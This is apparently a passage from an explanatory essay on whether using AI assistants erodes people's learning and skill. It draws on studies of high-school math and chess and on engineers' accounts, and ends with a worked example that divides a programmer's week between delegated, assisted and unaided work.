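The high-school mathematics experiment mentioned alongside the Trio trial bears more directly on how much of a task people hand over. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned nearly a thousand students to practise with textbooks and notes, a plain GPT-4 chat, or a version that gave hints. According to Dolan (2026), in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, there were four 90-minute sessions in fall 2023. In each, a teacher explained the topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam on the same concepts without books or laptops. The hint version of GPT-4 had hidden instructions, written with teachers' help, to guide students step by step and withhold the answer.

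| Compared with textbook and notes | Practice problems | Exam without help |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-4 | +48% | −17% |
| GPT-4 with hints | +127% | about the same |

Students with the hint version could ask for help as often as they liked, so the researchers prevented most of the loss by changing what the assistant revealed. But they also gave that version of the assistant the correct solutions. Plain GPT-4 didn't have them and was right only 51% of the time, and most of its users asked for answers and copied them. Some of the 17% loss may therefore come from practising with wrong answers, which a current model would seldom give in school mathematics.

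Students who got hints did more than twice as well in practice as students with textbooks, but no better in the exam. They believed they had done better, though, and the students with plain GPT-4 believed they had learned as much as everyone else. That should worry anyone who plans to decide how much help to use by how much they feel they are learning.

Averages can hide such differences between kinds of use. *AI Meets the Classroom* (Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting, 2024) found no overall effect of language models on learning in two laboratory experiments, but the effect varied with how students used them. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) likewise concludes from earlier research that learning depends on how the person and the assistant divide the reasoning.

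### Small doses that grow

Few people in these experiments had time to change their habits. The chess study that Hamsa Bastani described to Knowledge at Wharton lasted 12 weeks. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, reports that the 216 participants were chess club members with at least a year of training. They played against a computer of about their own level. According to the study's *Research platform overview*, the app alerted every player when they reached a critical position. One of the two groups, chosen at random, also had a button that revealed the best move.

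Stefanos Poulidis, who ran the study with Hamsa and Osbert Bastani, reports in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* that the players with the button improved by 30% and the others by 64%. Those with the button asked for help about five times a game at first and 11 times by the last week. They recognized the problem, and one said, "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on." Strong players fell into the habit as readily as beginners. Players who had spent the most hours a week on chess before the study also learned less with the button, but the gap was smaller.

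Part of the gap comes from practising less, because players with the button completed 24% fewer games. If improvement were proportional to games played, they would have improved by:

0.76 × 64% = 49%

That would account for 15 of the 34 points. Many of the volunteers said that pressing the button made training less rewarding, which makes this some of the better evidence that help on demand can reduce people's willingness to practise. Training was a hobby for them, so they could play less. Marit can't cut back like that at work, but she could read less of her Rust book.

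Asking for help harmed players' learning when the position was difficult but within their reach. It made little difference when the position was trivial or far beyond them. By that standard, Marit could let the agent look up every option letter she has forgotten, but she should be more careful with a memory leak she could find herself in an hour.

Engineers describe a similar growth in use. *How I use LLMs as a staff engineer in 2026* (Goedecke, 2026) says that a year earlier Goedecke did not let AI write whole changes to code he knew well. Now he starts every change by asking an agent, and opens tens of sessions a day. mkdev's *The Agentic Engineering Myth* describes the same progression, from autocomplete to a chat panel to agents that edit many files, much like the Anthropic engineer who ended up using Google Maps for the daily commute. Price matters here, as it did with the puzzles. *The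 artificial programmer* (2026) is by an engineer who got six months of free access to OpenAI's coding models, has used them every day since, and finds it "dangerously easy to stop doing the real work yourself".

But the chess tool stayed the same for 12 weeks, while coding agents became much better. Goedecke says he asks for help more because agents now correctly diagnose about 80% of the bugs he gives them. His use of them might have grown just as fast even if he had perfect self-control.

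### Remedies, and who has tested them

The simplest remedy is to keep doing some work without AI. Junior developers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) do this deliberately, including one with four months' experience. The study relied on self-reports, so whether the practice preserves their skill is unknown. A trial that randomly assigns extra training, as Gan and Gan propose, could answer the question, but no one seems to have run one with engineers.

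Making a first attempt before asking for help takes less effort. Torosyan suggests writing a few sentences, and points out that someone who can't write them probably doesn't understand the problem well enough to judge an answer. Software could also enforce a pause. Knowledge at Wharton suggests making learners wait 30 seconds for a hint, or limiting how many hints they can request in a session. The chess study did not test either idea, and 30 seconds is short for a programming fault that might take all morning to fix. Mehra and colleagues cite tools that make learners engage with a problem before seeing the code. Nobody appears to have tested a compulsory first attempt on experienced engineers.

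People who asked for explanations had better quiz scores in the Trio experiment, and people who asked for hints had better results in the fraction experiment, but in both, people chose how to use the assistant. Haldar, who calls himself a heavy adopter, thinks that discussing alternatives with a model might help developers learn more. This is plausible but untested, because no one has randomly assigned engineers to ask for explanations. Matheus Lima, another engineer in *Notes from the AI Coding Transition*, has a stricter rule that he can't ship a change he can't explain. An advantage of this rule is that a colleague can check whether he kept to it.

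Mehra and colleagues would rather keep the engineer's workflow and add teaching to it. Their prototype, SHIELD, runs inside a code editor and monitors Claude Code. In their example, an agent fixes how a payment service retries failed messages. The old code waited a fixed time before each retry. The new code waits longer after each failure and adds a random delay, so that thousands of failed messages aren't all retried at once.

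SHIELD records which concepts the developer has shown she understands. If a change uses a concept that seems new to her, it queues a question asking her to explain the key idea behind the change, which she can answer whenever she likes. A model grades the answer, offers a short lesson if she has missed something, and later checks whether the lesson worked. The researchers want SHIELD to ask questions only occasionally, because developers would learn to ignore a tool that quizzed them about every change.

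They have shown the prototype to colleagues at Accenture and report promising feedback, but have not yet run a user study. Its weak point seems to be that the queue is optional. An engineer with a deadline can leave 40 questions unanswered, and the chess players kept pressing the button even though they knew it was bad for them. Poulidis recommends that software decide when to help, and prefers alerts that point to an important decision without giving the answer. For Marit, that might mean an agent that marks a suspicious line and leaves the repair to her. Even that could do some harm, since the Polish endoscopists' tool also marked things without identifying them, and the doctors may have paid less attention on days without it.

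### What rationing gives up

An engineer who limits their use of a capable agent gets less done. In the first phase of their experiment, Borg and colleagues found that people using an assistant took 30.7% less time at the median, and they estimated a reduction of about 56% for habitual users. These figures are only a rough guide to what today's agents save, because the users were self-selected and the tools dated from late 2024. Sometimes the work would not get done at all without an agent. Nakazawa, an engineer who had no time to maintain a game he had written by hand, let an agent search it for faults, and the agent fixed 70 of them.

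Engineers may not get to choose how much help they use. The commenter who couldn't explain his own fix was working in a way that his company's leadership promoted. Newport's senior engineer says that careful review is easy to skip "when we are all trying to '10x' our velocity". If Marit spends Thursday finding a leak by hand while a colleague's agent closes nine tickets, she will look less productive to her manager. An engineer can't solve this alone, but a team could agree that everyone will do some work unaided.

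Some engineers argue that heavy use speeds up learning. *AI is making me dumber. Should I care?* supposes that its writer learns half as much from each task but can attempt more than twice as many, partly because he can start an agent at the end of the day when he is too tired to code. If both guesses are right, he learns more overall. Goedecke made a similar argument about the Trio results, but the speedup there was too small to support it. The speedup from a good agent may be large enough.

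An engineer at exe.dev went further and banned himself from writing code by hand in February. When an agent got stuck, he had to work out what it was missing. In exe.dev's *Engineering with AI*, he compares this to how he learned programming, by writing a lot of code and seeing it fail. He probably did learn quickly, but the skill he practised was directing agents. *My AI journey* reports that constant use of agents made it much easier to try new languages and frameworks, though its writer had burned out on AI by October.

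In *How much time does this demand*, an engineer describes getting much less from his extra attempts. He can now finish work such as a series of Ruby programming puzzles in hours or days instead of weeks or months. But he has retained so little that he wouldn't know how to write a program that prints "hello world", the usual first exercise. Someone who learns a twentieth as much per task has to do 20 times as many to learn the same amount, and people can't read fast enough to do that.

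### Dividing Marit's week

Suppose Marit has 30 hours a week for programming. She delegates routine work, such as updating libraries, to an AI assistant. She makes a first attempt at new features in Rust herself, then asks the assistant for criticism and explanations. She debugs the payment service without AI.

Newport's engineer did five days' work in two when he delegated, so an hour of delegation is worth 2.5 hours by hand. Borg and colleagues' median saving makes an assisted hour worth about 1.4. Nobody has measured how much practice each kind of hour provides. As a guess, let an assisted hour count for 70% of an unaided one, and a delegated hour for 10%:

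| Kind of work | Hours spent | Output, in hours by hand | Practice, in unaided hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated | 20 | 50 | 2 |
| Assisted | 6 | 8.4 | 4.2 |
| Unaided | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Whole week | 30 | 62.4 | 10.2 |

If she delegated everything, she would produce 75 hours' worth of work and get three hours of practice. Dividing the week reduces that output by 17% and more than triples her practice.

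The comparison depends heavily on the guess about how much practice an assisted hour provides. Moving an hour from delegation to unaided work reduces output by 1.5 hours and adds 0.9 hours of practice. Moving it to assisted work reduces output by 1.1 hours and adds 0.6 hours of practice, which is nearly as much practice per hour of output lost. But if an assisted hour counts for only 30% because reading explanations is poor practice, the same move adds just 0.2 hours, and the engineer would do much better to work unaided for fewer hours.

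Even with the divided week, she gets only about a third of the practice she had before 2025. In the invented example based on Gan and Gan's formula, her skill would fall from 100 to about 73 in two and a half years, compared with 63 if she delegated everything. The formula counts every hour of practice as equally useful, but a few hours a week may be enough to maintain a skill that took years to build.

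She can also choose what to practise. If she used to spend five hours a week finding faults, four unaided hours would preserve 80% of that practice, and by the same formula this skill would fall only to about 92. Her fluency in writing routine server code, which she now leaves to the agent, would fade faster than expected from the average for the week.
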